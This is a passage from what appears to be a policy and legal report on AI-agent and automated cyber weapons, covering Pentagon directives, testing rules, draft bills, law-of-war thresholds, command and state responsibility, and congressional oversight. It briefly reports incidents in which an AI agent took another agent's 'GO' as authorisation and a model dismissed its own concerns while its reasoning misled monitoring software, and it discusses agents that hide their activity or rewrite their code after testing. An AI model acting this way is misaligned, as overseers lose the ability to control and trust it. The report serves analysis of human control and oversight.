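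Little public evidence shows how strictly officials apply the review to ordinary weapons. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the process for any particular system. The Pentagon must now notify Congress when it waives the directive, but the directive does not cover cyber tools, so they need no waiver.

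### The revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and requires yearly reviews after that. The update is supposed to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum does not mention the cyberspace exclusion, but it also ordered a classified annex that might.

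Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in July. In early December, three months after the deadline, there was no public sign of a revised directive. The exclusion therefore remains in the latest publicly known version, but the Pentagon may have changed it without an announcement.

The effect of a revision is hard to predict. In a January 2026 strategy memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A department that believes this is unlikely to volunteer for more reviews. But CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that selects targets for drones and missiles should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon accepted that, it would have difficulty explaining why software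 that disables the target by itself should not count.

One part of the presidential memorandum already applies to cyber agents. It requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. ECHOTRIBBLE's agents would fit this definition badly because they would report as little as possible. But monitoring a system does not require anyone to judge an effect before it happens, and the memorandum creates no right that anyone could enforce in court. It also tells agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, so the military would have to control the off switch for its own agents.

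Congress has considered requiring human judgment by law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would make the directive's review process a legal requirement. Liang reports that operators would also have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and end its operation, and that the system would have to record how it selected targets. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House version would require guidelines for AI that supports or influences decisions about force, including software that only recommends a target.

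For cyber effects, the definitions may matter more than the principle. The Senate committee took substantial parts of its text from Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which defines "use of force" as "kinetic" military force. If the final act kept that definition, most cyber effects would fall outside the requirement for human judgment, even if the act never mentioned cyberspace. Kelly's proposed incident register is broader because it covers failures and near misses involving AI even when the system has not used force. An agent that entered the wrong network might therefore appear in the register even though no one had needed to approve its actions.

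An existing law has a similar gap. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. An offensive agent used only by a few dozen specialists would not have to be assessed under the act.

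### What Instruction 3600.03 adds

The Pentagon requires its forces to test cyber weapons, including automated ones. *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), the Department of War's Instruction 3600.03, took effect on 15 July 2026. It covers any code "employing decision logic to cause an attack effect" and specifically includes AI. Both an American tool with a counter like Stuxnet's and an AI agent would need testing. The NSA's signals intelligence tools remain under the agency's own testing rules.

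Before making a test plan, testers assess hazards, such as possible interactions with critical infrastructure or nuclear command systems. They then work through about 25 considerations. Some concern ordinary reliability, while others are closer to the failures described in the previous section, such as whether the tool could harm systems other than its target or whether someone else could take over and reuse it. The list also includes command and control, but the detailed standards are in a guidebook on a restricted website, so outsiders cannot check whether testers have to try stopping the tool partway through.

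Each service or command chooses an organisation to lead this work, which may be its own cyber component. The evaluators must be able to judge independently, record the conditions in which the tool would fail, and keep evaluating it after operators start using it. A separate Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, assesses programmes on an oversight list. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut this office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate committee would give the office more work on autonomous weapons.

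None of this requires a person to approve an effect or watch the tool while it runs. The tests give a commander confidence that a tool "performs as designed", but an automatic counterattack could do that and still hit a hospital. Testing for collateral damage might reveal that risk in general, but it could not identify what shares a network with a target the software picks after testing.

The instruction's testing rules also leave gaps for AI agents. They exclude unmodified public software and techniques that use functions already present in the target, so the Army would have to test the agent, but not every public tool it might download or every command it might give to the enemy's own machines. Developers must report changes to a tool, and the lead organisation decides which changes need a new test. This works when a developer makes the change, but an agent that writes new code inside an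 enemy network may change its own behaviour after the last test.

In an emergency, a combatant commander who uses a tool under his or her own authorities may also waive some, but not all, of the testing considerations. If the operation comes under Cyber Command's authorities, the head of Cyber Command decides, and a waiver of unlimited length may be requested. Testers must complete the missing tests later. The 2012 directive was stricter about autonomous weapons, since only the deputy defence secretary, a civilian, could waive the senior review, and nobody could waive the legal review.

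The waiver rules also suggest that some authority to use cyber capabilities exists outside Fort Meade. The Department of War assumes that combatant commanders may use them under "the CCDR's authorities", meaning their own, and lets a designee sign a waiver request. The instruction does not show how much authority exists there, and a combatant commander is still several levels above a brigade.

### The 2023 Declaration and the UN talks

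In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which dozens of states have since endorsed. It applies to military AI in general, not only to weapons, and does not exclude cyberspace, so it would cover an AI agent that carries out cyber attacks. The endorsing states say that they should be able to detect unintended consequences and switch off systems that behave in unintended ways, and that senior officials should oversee the most consequential uses.

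The declaration covers more than Directive 3000.09 but binds states less. It is not a treaty, so a government that ignores it breaks no law. It also lets each state decide what counts as adequate oversight. A state could endorse it, send an agent with a rarely used off switch into a foreign network, and still claim that it had complied.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons may produce stronger rules, but these probably won't cover most cyber effects. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that a growing number of states and campaign groups want to regulate or ban lethal autonomous weapons for ethical reasons. In November 2026, after thirteen years of discussion, states meeting in Geneva agreed to begin drafting rules. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to write them and that governments have not decided whether they will be binding.

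These talks concern lethal weapons. Software that interrupts a data feed for an hour would hardly qualify, nor would most other effects that field units might want. The difficult cases are cyber effects that kill indirectly, such as by opening a dam or cutting power to an intensive care ward. The negotiators could cover these effects if they defined a weapon by the harm it causes, but would probably leave them out if they defined it as a machine that selects and fires at targets.

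### Can a person judge at machine speed?

A rule requiring human approval may add very little if the person has no time or information. The detector in the previous section raised about 110 alarms a day, of which 100 were false. At ten minutes each, checking them would take just over 18 hours, so three people working in shifts could do it. But an attack like the one on the Ukrainian bank would be over before the first reviewer had finished reading the alarm. If their superiors demanded an answer within seconds, the reviewers would probably learn to approve everything, and the system would make 100 mistaken strikes a day despite having human approval for each one.

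Kate Devitt argues in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) that people can exercise their judgment before a weapon acts. Devitt compares a military order to the advance care directive that patients write in case they later become unable to decide for themselves. A commander could likewise take time to consult lawyers and engineers, then sign an "advance control directive" for actions too fast for anyone to follow or so slow that no one would stay attentive. Campaigners usually ask for "meaningful human control", which suggests a person supervising the weapon as it acts. Devitt puts more weight on the order given beforehand.

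The comparison is helpful but flawed. A patient's directive mostly affects the patient, whereas a commander's affects people who never agreed to it. Doctors can also notice when a situation is not what the patient had in mind, while software may fail to detect such a mismatch, as in the case of the radar in the refugee camp. An advance decision therefore needs limits narrow enough that the commander can foresee most of what will happen within them.

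Senator Adam Schiff's U.S. Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, offers a model for limits on automated cyber effects, although he wrote it for lethal weapons. Under the bill, people would decide what a system may do, what it may target, and where, when and in what circumstances it may operate. The system could not widen any of these limits without explicit human permission. If it could not finish its task within them, it would have to stop until a person had reconsidered.

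The bill also distinguishes between a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, and a type of target, such as a model of tank. This distinction would be useful for cyber effects. If a commander allows a tool to interrupt three radars that analysts have already mapped, people have selected the targets and have some idea of what else is on those networks. If the commander allows it to interrupt any radar of a certain model, the software will choose the target, and it may choose one that no analyst has examined.

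The severity of the effect matters as well. A commander can reasonably give software more freedom over the target if the effect is mild and ends by itself. The table shows one way to combine the two.

| How people specified the target | Brief effect that ends by itself | Lasting damage |
|---|---|---|
| Individual machines that analysts have studied | Advance permission is enough | A person confirms shortly before the effect |
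| A type of machine that the software recognises | Advance permission, but only on closed military networks and for a short period | A person confirms each target |
| Whoever appears to be attacking | Automatic blocking on one's own network only | No automatic effect |

The person who signs the permission has to consider what depends on the target as well as how long the interruption lasts. Losing a radar feed for an hour is a brief interruption for the radar's owner, but a power cut of the same length could kill a patient on a ventilator.

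### Making the limits hold

Written limits are useful only if the software cannot get around them. Incidents in 2026 suggest that it sometimes can. One of OpenAI's agents accepted another agent's "GO" as authorisation, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 found reasons to dismiss its own concerns. An instruction to wait for approval would therefore be weak protection if the agent also decided what counted as approval.

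A stronger method is to make inaction the default and keep the means of causing the effect out of the agent's reach. DeepLocker, an IBM demonstration, kept its harmful code encrypted until it recognised a particular person. A military tool could keep its code encrypted until an officer sent a key. The agent could map the radar's network and make all the preparations, but it could not run the locked code however good its reasons seemed. Its ordinary permissions would also need limits, because an agent that can give commands to enemy machines may be able to switch some of them off without the locked code.

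Default inaction also has a military drawback, because a brigade that has lost contact with headquarters cannot receive a key. Advocates of delegation worry about exactly this situation, and an enemy who knew of the rule could jam the link to keep the tool locked. A compromise could follow the U.S. Senate bill's rule for uncrewed vehicles, under which a system that loses communications may attack only targets that an authorised operator has already selected. Under a similar rule, a brigade could hold the key for the three mapped radars and use it while cut off, but the tool could not search for a fourth.

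Defensive software needs to act without prior approval by default, because an attack like the one on the Ukrainian bank leaves no time to ask for it. The software can block traffic on its owner's network immediately and a person can review the decision afterwards, but an effect in someone else's network has to wait for a person's approval.

Stopping a tool that is already running is harder because a stop command needs a working link. Stuxnet's operators lost theirs, and could not have cleaned the controllers at Natanz anyway. A permission that expires would avoid part of this problem. For example, a tool could go dormant unless it receives a renewal every six hours. If the two governments agree to a ceasefire, its operators can stop sending renewals, and the tool will be inactive within six hours even if they have lost contact with it. A shorter interval would stop the tool sooner, but would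 give the enemy more messages to detect and more chances to disarm it by jamming. Expiry cannot undo damage, so a renewable permission suits effects that have not started yet or that end when the tool stops.

Records can show whether the advance decision was a good one, though they cannot prevent an effect. Schiff's and Kelly's bills both require records of the data behind each target selection, the system's decision logic and what its operators did. For example, a commander could learn from these records that a permission for one type of radar had led the software to two civilian weather stations, and then narrow the next permission. For AI agents, the log should include the commands they gave as well as their written reasoning, because Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitoring software.

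Secrecy makes such records hard to keep. ECHOTRIBBLE's agents are supposed to delete themselves when they finish, and sending back a full log first could reveal them. The Army could accept a short summary from an agent that only mapped a network and insist on a full log from one that caused damage. If it cannot retrieve a record in either case, it has no good way to learn whether its limits worked.

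These methods answer the objection about speed fairly well when people know the targets beforehand, but they do not justify the automatic counterattack. An officer who switches one on has judged the detector, and perhaps the type of response, but even with a month to decide could not have judged any of the 100 innocent targets it will select that day.

Setting limits in advance would also allow armed forces to give tools to more units without giving those units authority over them. Schiff's bill would make the highest-ranking officer with command over a system responsible for judgment and control. If Cyber Command kept command of the tools that brigades carried, that officer could be the four-star general at Fort Meade. A colonel's soldiers might then carry the tool to within range of a radar and switch it on, under limits that someone else had set months earlier.

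## Who is legally answerable for a delegated or automated cyber effect?

Who is legally answerable depends first on whether the effect was an "attack". In the law of war, an attack is an act of violence against the adversary, and most targeting rules apply only to attacks. Anyone who plans or decides on one must aim only at military objectives (distinction), hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality), and take feasible precautions to spare civilians. Effects too mild to count as attacks come under fewer and vaguer rules.

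The Joint Chiefs of Staff use "attack" for any cyber action that takes a function away from the user, including many that are not attacks in the legal sense.

### Is a six-hour telephone outage an attack?

Software might shut down a telephone exchange in an enemy city for six hours, break no equipment, and leave the exchange working as before.

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual gives no test for when a cyber operation becomes an attack. Bobenrieth and Watts found that its cyber chapter refers readers to a general section that doesn't define "attack" either. But the chapter does exclude operations with only temporary or reversible effects, such as interference with communications. An American lawyer would therefore probably conclude that the outage was not an attack. Israel's government would agree, because it counts only operations that cause physical damage. France's defence ministry would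 disagree, because it counts an operation as an attack if the targets "no longer provide the service for which they were implemented", even temporarily.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is an influential but unofficial account of the law by an international group of experts. They agreed that a cyber operation can be violent because of its consequences, such as death, injury or damage, but they split over whether loss of function is enough. A minority thought it never was, while the majority thought it could be but disagreed about how much function the target must lose and what restoring that function must require.

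| Position | Test | The six-hour outage |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Temporary or reversible effects fall below the threshold | Not an attack |
| Israel | Physical damage | Not an attack |
| Tallinn experts, minority | Loss of function is not enough | Not an attack |
| Tallinn experts, majority | Loss of function may be enough | Depends on the extent of the loss and the repair |
| France | Loss of service, even for a short time | An attack |

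If only civilians use the exchange, shutting it down would be unlawful on the French view, but on the American view a commander could do it if it was militarily necessary. If the enemy army uses the exchange too, it may be a lawful target on either view, though a French officer would still have to weigh the harm to civilians. If planners can foresee that people will die because nobody can call an ambulance, then by the Tallinn experts' reasoning the outage would be an attack even though no equipment breaks, which could change the answer.

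The majority view among the Tallinn experts makes the law depend partly on how the other side repairs its equipment, which neither a commander nor software can determine beforehand. The French test is easier to apply in advance, but taken literally it might also cover ordinary radio jamming, which armies have long treated as less than an attack. The American position gives the clearest answer in this case but protects civilians least.

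Deleting data raises a similar problem. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that destroying data was not in itself an attack, because data are intangible. On that view, wiping a city's pension records would not count as an attack unless it foreseeably caused physical harm. Allies disagree enough about the threshold for an attack that NATO left it out of a recent joint publication, so officers from two member states could receive opposite advice about the same tool.

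### What law applies below the threshold?

Operations below the threshold still have legal limits. Under the US Manual, they may target civilians or civilian property only if militarily necessary. The 1907 Hague Regulations also forbid destroying or seizing enemy property unless the necessities of war "imperatively" demand it. Bobenrieth and Watts explain that this may mean no other option would bring a similar advantage.

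It is unclear whether this stricter rule covers the telephone exchange, because the Manual does not explain what counts as seizure, destruction or even property in a computer network. Locking the exchange's engineers out for six hours looks a lot like seizure, since the operators would control the equipment and exclude its owner. If it is, an American commander who had avoided the rules on attacks might have to show that nothing else would have worked.

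Additional Protocol I, added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977, also requires "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) applies this to everything armed forces do with a view to combat, while others think it covers only attacks. Under the ICRC's reading, the planners would have to consider the ambulances whether or not the outage counted as an attack. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it, and the Manual mentions constant care only as a duty accepted by the parties to the protocol.

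### What does delegation change?

Delegation leaves the threshold the same but changes who has to apply it. The duty to take precautions falls on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. If Cyber Command sets the limits on a tool and a colonel chooses when to use it, both probably have this duty.

The law requires only precautions that are feasible in the circumstances, and a brigade may be able to check less than commanders at Fort Meade because it lacks access to national intelligence. Delegation could therefore leave civilians less well protected even if everyone obeyed the law. One remedy would be to treat the decision to delegate as part of the planning, so that the senior officer who gave a brigade the tool also had to consider what the brigade could not check.

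Bobenrieth and Watts are more concerned about the lawyers. If headquarters scatter and commanders gain more authority, generalists will have to answer questions that cyber specialists handled before. The Defense Department's Law of War Manual runs to more than 1,200 pages, but only fifteen deal with cyber operations. The Pentagon announced the Manual's third update in July 2023 (*Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*). None of the substantive changes affected the cyber chapter, according to *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point. Unless the Pentagon has rewritten the chapter since, a brigade's lawyer would be working from guidance that is substantively unchanged since 2015.

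Bobenrieth and Watts want the Pentagon to state its views more clearly, partly because such statements help to shape international law. But a government may benefit from being vague. Declaring that a six-hour outage is an attack would restrict the United States' own operations, while declaring that such an outage is never an attack would give it less reason to complain when an enemy switched off American exchanges. A military lawyer with ten minutes to advise a colonel still needs an answer, and the Pentagon could provide one in classified guidance.

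The Lieber Institute is preparing the *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, and experts met in April 2026 to discuss state responsibility for operations that use AI. Like the *Tallinn Manual*, the new manual could influence governments without binding them.

### The operator and the developer

Haataja regards autonomous cyber capabilities as tools of the people who use them, not as separate legal entities. An operator who releases software knowing that it will wreck a hospital's computers therefore cannot shift legal responsibility to the software, even if the software determined when the damage occurred.

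An operator is harder to hold responsible when the software finds a hospital by itself. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires intent or knowledge for a war crime. Knowledge of a consequence means awareness that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which the court's judges have interpreted as virtual certainty, so recklessness is not enough. An operator who thought there was a one in twenty chance of hitting a hospital would be taking a terrible risk but would probably not meet this standard.

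Automatic counterattacks might be an exception. The detector described earlier produced an average of 100 false alarms a day. An officer who knew this and still connected it to software that destroys computers would be almost certain to harm innocent people, without knowing which ones. A prosecutor could argue that the officer therefore acted with knowledge of the harm. The officer could reply that the software was aimed at attackers, and that the crime of intentionally directing attacks at civilians requires more than foreseeing mistakes. If the software only interrupted the computers for a few hours, the officer could also cite the American and Israeli positions to argue that it made no "attack".

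Developers are further from the decision to use the software. A developer who knowingly helped a commander attack civilians could be an accomplice, but an ordinary programming mistake would not meet that standard. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) think manufacturers and developers might instead face claims under domestic law, such as a suit for damages.

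It may also be hard to decide who the developer is. Task Force Lexington builds agents inside Army Cyber Command, so military superiors supervise its members' work. ECHOTRIBBLE's software would come from a contractor. If the Army retrained the contractor's agent after a mistake and the agent then disabled a clinic, the Army and the contractor could each blame the other's work.

### Can software be a subordinate?

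Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. The Rome Statute requires that the commander had effective control over them, knew or "should have known" about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures. The doctrine clearly applies when soldiers use software to commit a war crime. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that the software itself can also be the subordinate.

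Buchan and Tsagourias point out that soldiers, like software, make their own decisions within limits set by a superior. A commander can instruct, monitor, correct and withdraw software, much as with a soldier. Some other signs of control the ICC looks for, such as the power to promote or discipline, make little sense for a program. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a commander could meet the duty to repress crimes by repairing the software or taking it out of use, because the court defines "repress" broadly enough to include restraining or holding back.

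Software has no guilty mind, so it is not obvious how it can commit a crime. Buchan and Tsagourias consider whether a program might have the required knowledge, because it can detect circumstances and predict results. But they prefer a simpler argument, that a commander can be responsible for a wrongful act even if it was committed without a guilty mind. For example, a soldier with a severe mental impairment who kills civilians may not be guilty, but a commander who could have prevented the killings can still be responsible.

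Calling software a subordinate mainly lowers the standard of fault. A prosecutor must generally prove that a commander who used software as a tool intended the crime or knew it would happen, but if the software is a subordinate, it may be enough to prove that the commander should have known, which is close to negligence. For example, if an agent mistakes a civilian network for a military one during an exercise, and the commander sends it into battle without having the fault corrected, the commander could be liable when it repeats the mistake. This could be so even if the commander neither wanted nor expected the repeat, and a lack of technical expertise would not be an excuse.

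This would close much of the gap between intention and accident, but a court may not accept it. Buchan and Tsagourias cite no case in which judges treated software as a subordinate. The Rome Statute refers to "forces" under a commander, and it bars judges from extending the definition of a crime by analogy. It may also be unfair to convict a commander of a war crime that nobody intended. Buchan and Tsagourias would reduce this problem by punishing the commander for neglecting a duty, not for the crime itself. International judges have disagreed about whether the doctrine punishes the neglect or the crime.

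Haataja's view seems closer to how armies use software, since nobody would call a computer-guided missile a subordinate. If states want to punish careless use of such tools, making it an offence would be more honest than treating a program as a soldier. They can already punish some careless use under their own military law. That may matter more in practice than the Rome Statute, because the United States, Russia, China and Israel are not parties to it.

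Even if software can be a subordinate, a commander must have effective control over it to be convicted of failing to control it. A commander has little control over a tool that acts in a fraction of a second or inside a closed network, and none over software that pursues goals outside its orders. A conviction would therefore be harder to secure when the software is less controllable. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that a reasonable commander would not release a weapon without being able to control it, reliably predict its behaviour or test it. A commander who does so is careless, but that does not prove effective control, which is a separate requirement.

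They also suggest that if a tool in an enemy's closed network is about to cause criminal harm and its operators can no longer reach it, the commander may have to warn the enemy that it is there. The warning could save a hospital, but few commanders would welcome giving it, because it would also reveal the tool and the way into the network.

Software can also remain in a network after the officer who planted it has moved to another post. International courts have generally refused to hold a new commander responsible for crimes committed under a predecessor. But a tool with an automated trigger may not have caused any harm by the time the new commander takes over. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a new commander who knows that such a tool will cause a crime must take reasonable steps to stop it. A handover between commanders should therefore include a list of every tool that has not yet been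 triggered.

### When the state is responsible and nobody is guilty

Lawyers speak of a "responsibility gap" when software causes serious harm but no individual had the intent, knowledge or control needed for a conviction. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's 2016 proposal that states should answer for such harm under a system of "war torts". A case under this system would resemble a claim for damages more than a criminal trial.

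Existing law partly settles who is answerable. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, whatever a state's organs do counts as the state's conduct, and armed forces are such an organ. A court would not have to determine whether a soldier or a program chose the target, and it would have to find intent only if the rule in question requires it.

Haataja imagines an AI version of Stuxnet that finds its own way to stop Iran's centrifuges and unexpectedly causes serious physical damage in another country. The state that released it would have used force against that country without meaning to. But it would not have broken the rule against intervention there, because that rule covers deliberate coercion and the state meant to coerce only Iran.

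The law on milder effects is less certain, because governments disagree about when a cyber operation violates sovereignty. France and Iran suggest that any unauthorised entry into their systems is a violation. New Zealand does not regard every intrusion as one, and Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that a state can break. A worm that spread to a foreign office and did nothing there might therefore be unlawful under France's view but not under New Zealand's.

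A state at war is also not responsible for every mistake its software makes. If an agent hits an enemy hospital even though its operators took all feasible precautions, the state may not have broken the rules on attacks. The same accident in a neutral country would be easier to treat as a breach, because the state had no right to damage anything there.

A government whose software struck back at an apparent attacker might claim self-defence. For that claim to hold, Haataja's imaginary system, Chaos, would have to establish which state was behind the operation, whether the operation was serious enough to be an armed attack, whether blocking it or negotiating would be enough, and how much force was proportionate. If Chaos found foreign software in the controls of a dam, it could usually just delete the software, so using force would be hard to justify. If it identified the wrong state, its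 owner would have used force against a country that had not attacked it.

### Why attribution can still defeat a claim

State responsibility helps a victim only if the victim can show whose software caused the harm. Forged clues can point to another country, as they did after the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics. Agents may make attribution harder. ECHOTRIBBLE's agents would delete themselves, and an agent that writes its own code may leave fewer traces of a particular programmer's habits. The best evidence may also come from an intelligence source that the victim's government does not want to reveal in court.

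When a government uses private hackers who are not part of the state, the victim generally has to prove that the state directed or controlled the operation. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice found that financing, organising and equipping a rebel force, and even selecting its targets, did not make the state responsible for everything the force did. The same question could arise for the United States if one of the American companies that may now attack foreign criminal groups with government approval disabled the wrong server. Washington's approval might make the victim's claim easier to prove, but would not necessarily be enough.

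Identifying the attacker does not guarantee compensation. The United States charged Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya in 2020, but Nayak and colleagues note that no state has been held accountable for the damage. A government can usually refuse to appear before an international court unless it has accepted the court's jurisdiction. The legal rule is therefore more useful to most victims in diplomacy and sanctions than in court.

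### Reviewing a weapon that changes

States can prevent some of these disputes by checking a weapon's legality before they use it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews weapons under its own policy. Nayak and colleagues write that no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon. Governments usually keep such reviews secret, so this is weak evidence that no state has conducted one.

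A tool may also go unreviewed if its owner does not consider it a weapon. Some lawyers use that word only for tools meant to carry out attacks, so the disagreement over what counts as an attack also affects which tools are reviewed. France would have good reason to review the software that shuts down the telephone exchange, while a state with a narrower definition of an attack might not.

Legal review works best when the weapon stays the same. Lawyers can examine how Stuxnet's fixed instructions would behave in normal use and reach a conclusion that holds for every copy. An agent that changes after review creates the same difficulty for lawyers as it does for testers. A substantial change calls for a new review, but nobody can hold one in the few seconds before an agent runs code it has just written.

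One solution is for the lawyers to review an agent's limits instead of every action it could take. They could approve an agent that may enter only listed networks and cannot cause lasting damage, provided that something outside the agent enforces those limits. They could also name the changes that would cancel the approval, such as a new model, a new type of target or access to more networks. Buchan and Tsagourias similarly suggest that a commander should allow automatic updates only if they cannot weaken the software's ability to comply with the law.

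This would make review possible even if the agent remained unpredictable. If the lawyers cannot find limits that would keep the agent's actions lawful in almost any situation it might meet, they should refuse to approve it.

### A score for human control

In a more ambitious proposal, Nayak and colleagues score how well a state controls an autonomous cyber weapon and connect the score to the state's legal responsibility. They rate each system from 0 to 1 on five questions, multiply each rating by a weight, and add the results.

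| Question | Weight | Stuxnet | Industroyer2 | Imagined defensive system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the state understand how it behaves? | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| Can the state predict its targets? | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Can someone override it? | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Is there time to step in? | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Can outsiders audit its actions? | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
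| Total | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.91 |

The passing score depends on the target. With these weights, it is 0.7π + 0.3(1 − 1/*R*), where π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target is civilian and *R* is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm, which Nayak and colleagues set at 15. If π is 0.85, a system needs 0.875 to pass. If the targets are certainly civilian, it needs 0.98.

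All eleven real operations they scored fell well short, with totals between 0.19 and 0.66. The imagined system, which had a stop button, complete logs and a ban on disruptive action outside its owner's networks, passed as long as π was no higher than 0.90. But when three copies of a language model independently applied the same scoring rules, they gave it between 0.80 and 0.82, so it failed at a π of 0.85. Nayak and colleagues report this and call the pass the weakest claim in their paper. The three ratings were close, but copies of one model can share the same errors, so their closeness is not strong evidence that human experts would agree.

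Some of the scores are hard to accept. Industroyer2 gets only 0.15 for predictability, although the scoring rules award 1 when the state can list the targets in advance, and Sandworm's operators had chosen eight substations. Correcting this would raise the total from 0.19 to about 0.40, which is still a clear failure. The operators' choice of targets also makes it unclear why Industroyer2 is in the sample, since Nayak and colleagues define an autonomous cyber weapon as one that selects its own targets. They also give the lower rating wherever public information is missing. This makes their finding that every real operation fails more likely, although they describe it as a bias against that finding.

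The law sets no fixed ratio of military advantage to civilian harm, and Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that no court has adopted theirs. Their formula also measures control, which does not by itself make an attack lawful. A system with perfect ratings would score 1 and pass even if its only target was a working civilian hospital, which is unlawful to attack however well the attacker controls the weapon. The five questions are more useful as a checklist for a weapons review, where a very poor answer to one could block approval whatever the total score.

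Nayak and colleagues also propose a treaty rule on state responsibility. A state that authorised an autonomous cyber weapon would be responsible for harm the weapon caused within the limits of its authorisation, even if no person chose the target. The state could avoid responsibility by showing that the weapon had passed the test and that the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits.

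This exception could weaken existing law. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state remains responsible when its organs exceed their authority or disobey instructions. If a well-tested agent left its permitted network and disabled a foreign clinic, the proposed treaty might excuse the state when victims most need someone held responsible. Deleting the exception would solve this problem, but the victim would still have to prove who sent the agent, because Nayak and colleagues assume that investigators have already identified the responsible state.

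## Can legislatures and civilian officials still oversee these operations?

A foreign victim may never learn who sent an agent into its network, but the legislature of the country that sent it can ask its own government. In the United States, the Pentagon has to tell Congress about some cyber operations within two days and brief it on the others every quarter. These requirements suit large operations that senior officials plan and approve one at a time much better than hundreds of small effects carried out under one standing approval. Delegation and automation would both make the second case more common.

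### What autonomy takes away from a legislature

Governments already conduct many operations that the public hardly notices and that need no vote on sending troops. In *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, University of Virginia law professor Deeks (2020) expects autonomous cyber tools to weaken legislatures further. Legislators may not know that a tool exists, because budget laws do not always describe weapons in detail. They may not know the rules for using it either. Congress struggled for months to see NSPM-13, the memorandum on delegating cyber authority, before the White House showed it to lawmakers in early 2020.

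Legislators may also fail to understand what officials tell them. Deeks cites an NSA programme that collected telephone records. In 2013 the head of US intelligence admitted that the agency had unintentionally misdescribed the programme to the court that supervised it, because parts of the NSA had lacked a shared understanding of how the system worked.

Congress has few legal grounds for demanding a say before a cyber operation. Government lawyers hold that the president needs advance approval from Congress only for "war in a constitutional sense", which depends on how many troops go abroad and in what circumstances. A cyber exchange puts hardly any American troops at risk, so it almost never qualifies. An automatic response also leaves no time to consult a committee. Later oversight is also difficult because journalists have no war zone to visit or soldiers there to interview, and investigators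 may struggle to reconstruct why the software acted as it did.

Autonomy accounts for only part of this. If a president can order an automated effect without a vote, the same is true of an effect that an officer starts by hand, and secrecy hides both. The argument about speed is strong for an automatic counterattack but weak for a planted tool like Stuxnet, because officials could consult someone during the long preparation. Deeks accepts that people still choose and study many targets in advance, and suggests that legislators ask where operators have already gained access for future operations.

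Congress has set one limit that would be hard for software to meet. A 2018 law lets the president and the defence secretary authorise Cyber Command to disrupt an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. Deeks writes that an automatic system could operate under this law only if it could recognise attacks from those four countries. She adds that a fifth country could fake an attack by one of them to provoke a response, and that a president might claim constitutional authority to act without the law.

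### Who gains influence inside the government

Deeks expects influence to move from foreign, justice and intelligence officials to defence officials as well. The armed forces build and run the tools, and diplomats may not understand the tools well enough to judge their risks or whether they serve a policy. Within each department, programmers and operators would gain influence over lawyers, except those who learn to work with them.

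Automated tools could also give other departments time to take part, because designers have to set a tool's limits before anyone uses it. Under President Obama, agencies argued for weeks over whether to warn countries that hosted servers used by the Islamic State before American operators sabotaged them. Officials could settle such a question once, when they decide which countries' servers a tool may affect. Deeks therefore wants several departments to write the standing rules of engagement together. She would also lend government lawyers to technology offices and cyber experts to policy offices, and reward people whose careers include such posts.

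However, nothing guarantees that the other departments will be invited. Military lawyers review weapons without lawyers from outside the Pentagon, and the armed forces might not want to share decisions about their software. NSPM-13 had also reduced the role of other agencies before AI agents were available, so the shift towards defence officials does not depend on autonomy. Diplomats who are excluded from decisions about manual operations will probably also be excluded from the design of automated ones.

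### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Four sections of *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, set out the main reporting duties. The reports go to the "congressional defense committees", meaning the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers, but not the foreign affairs committees.

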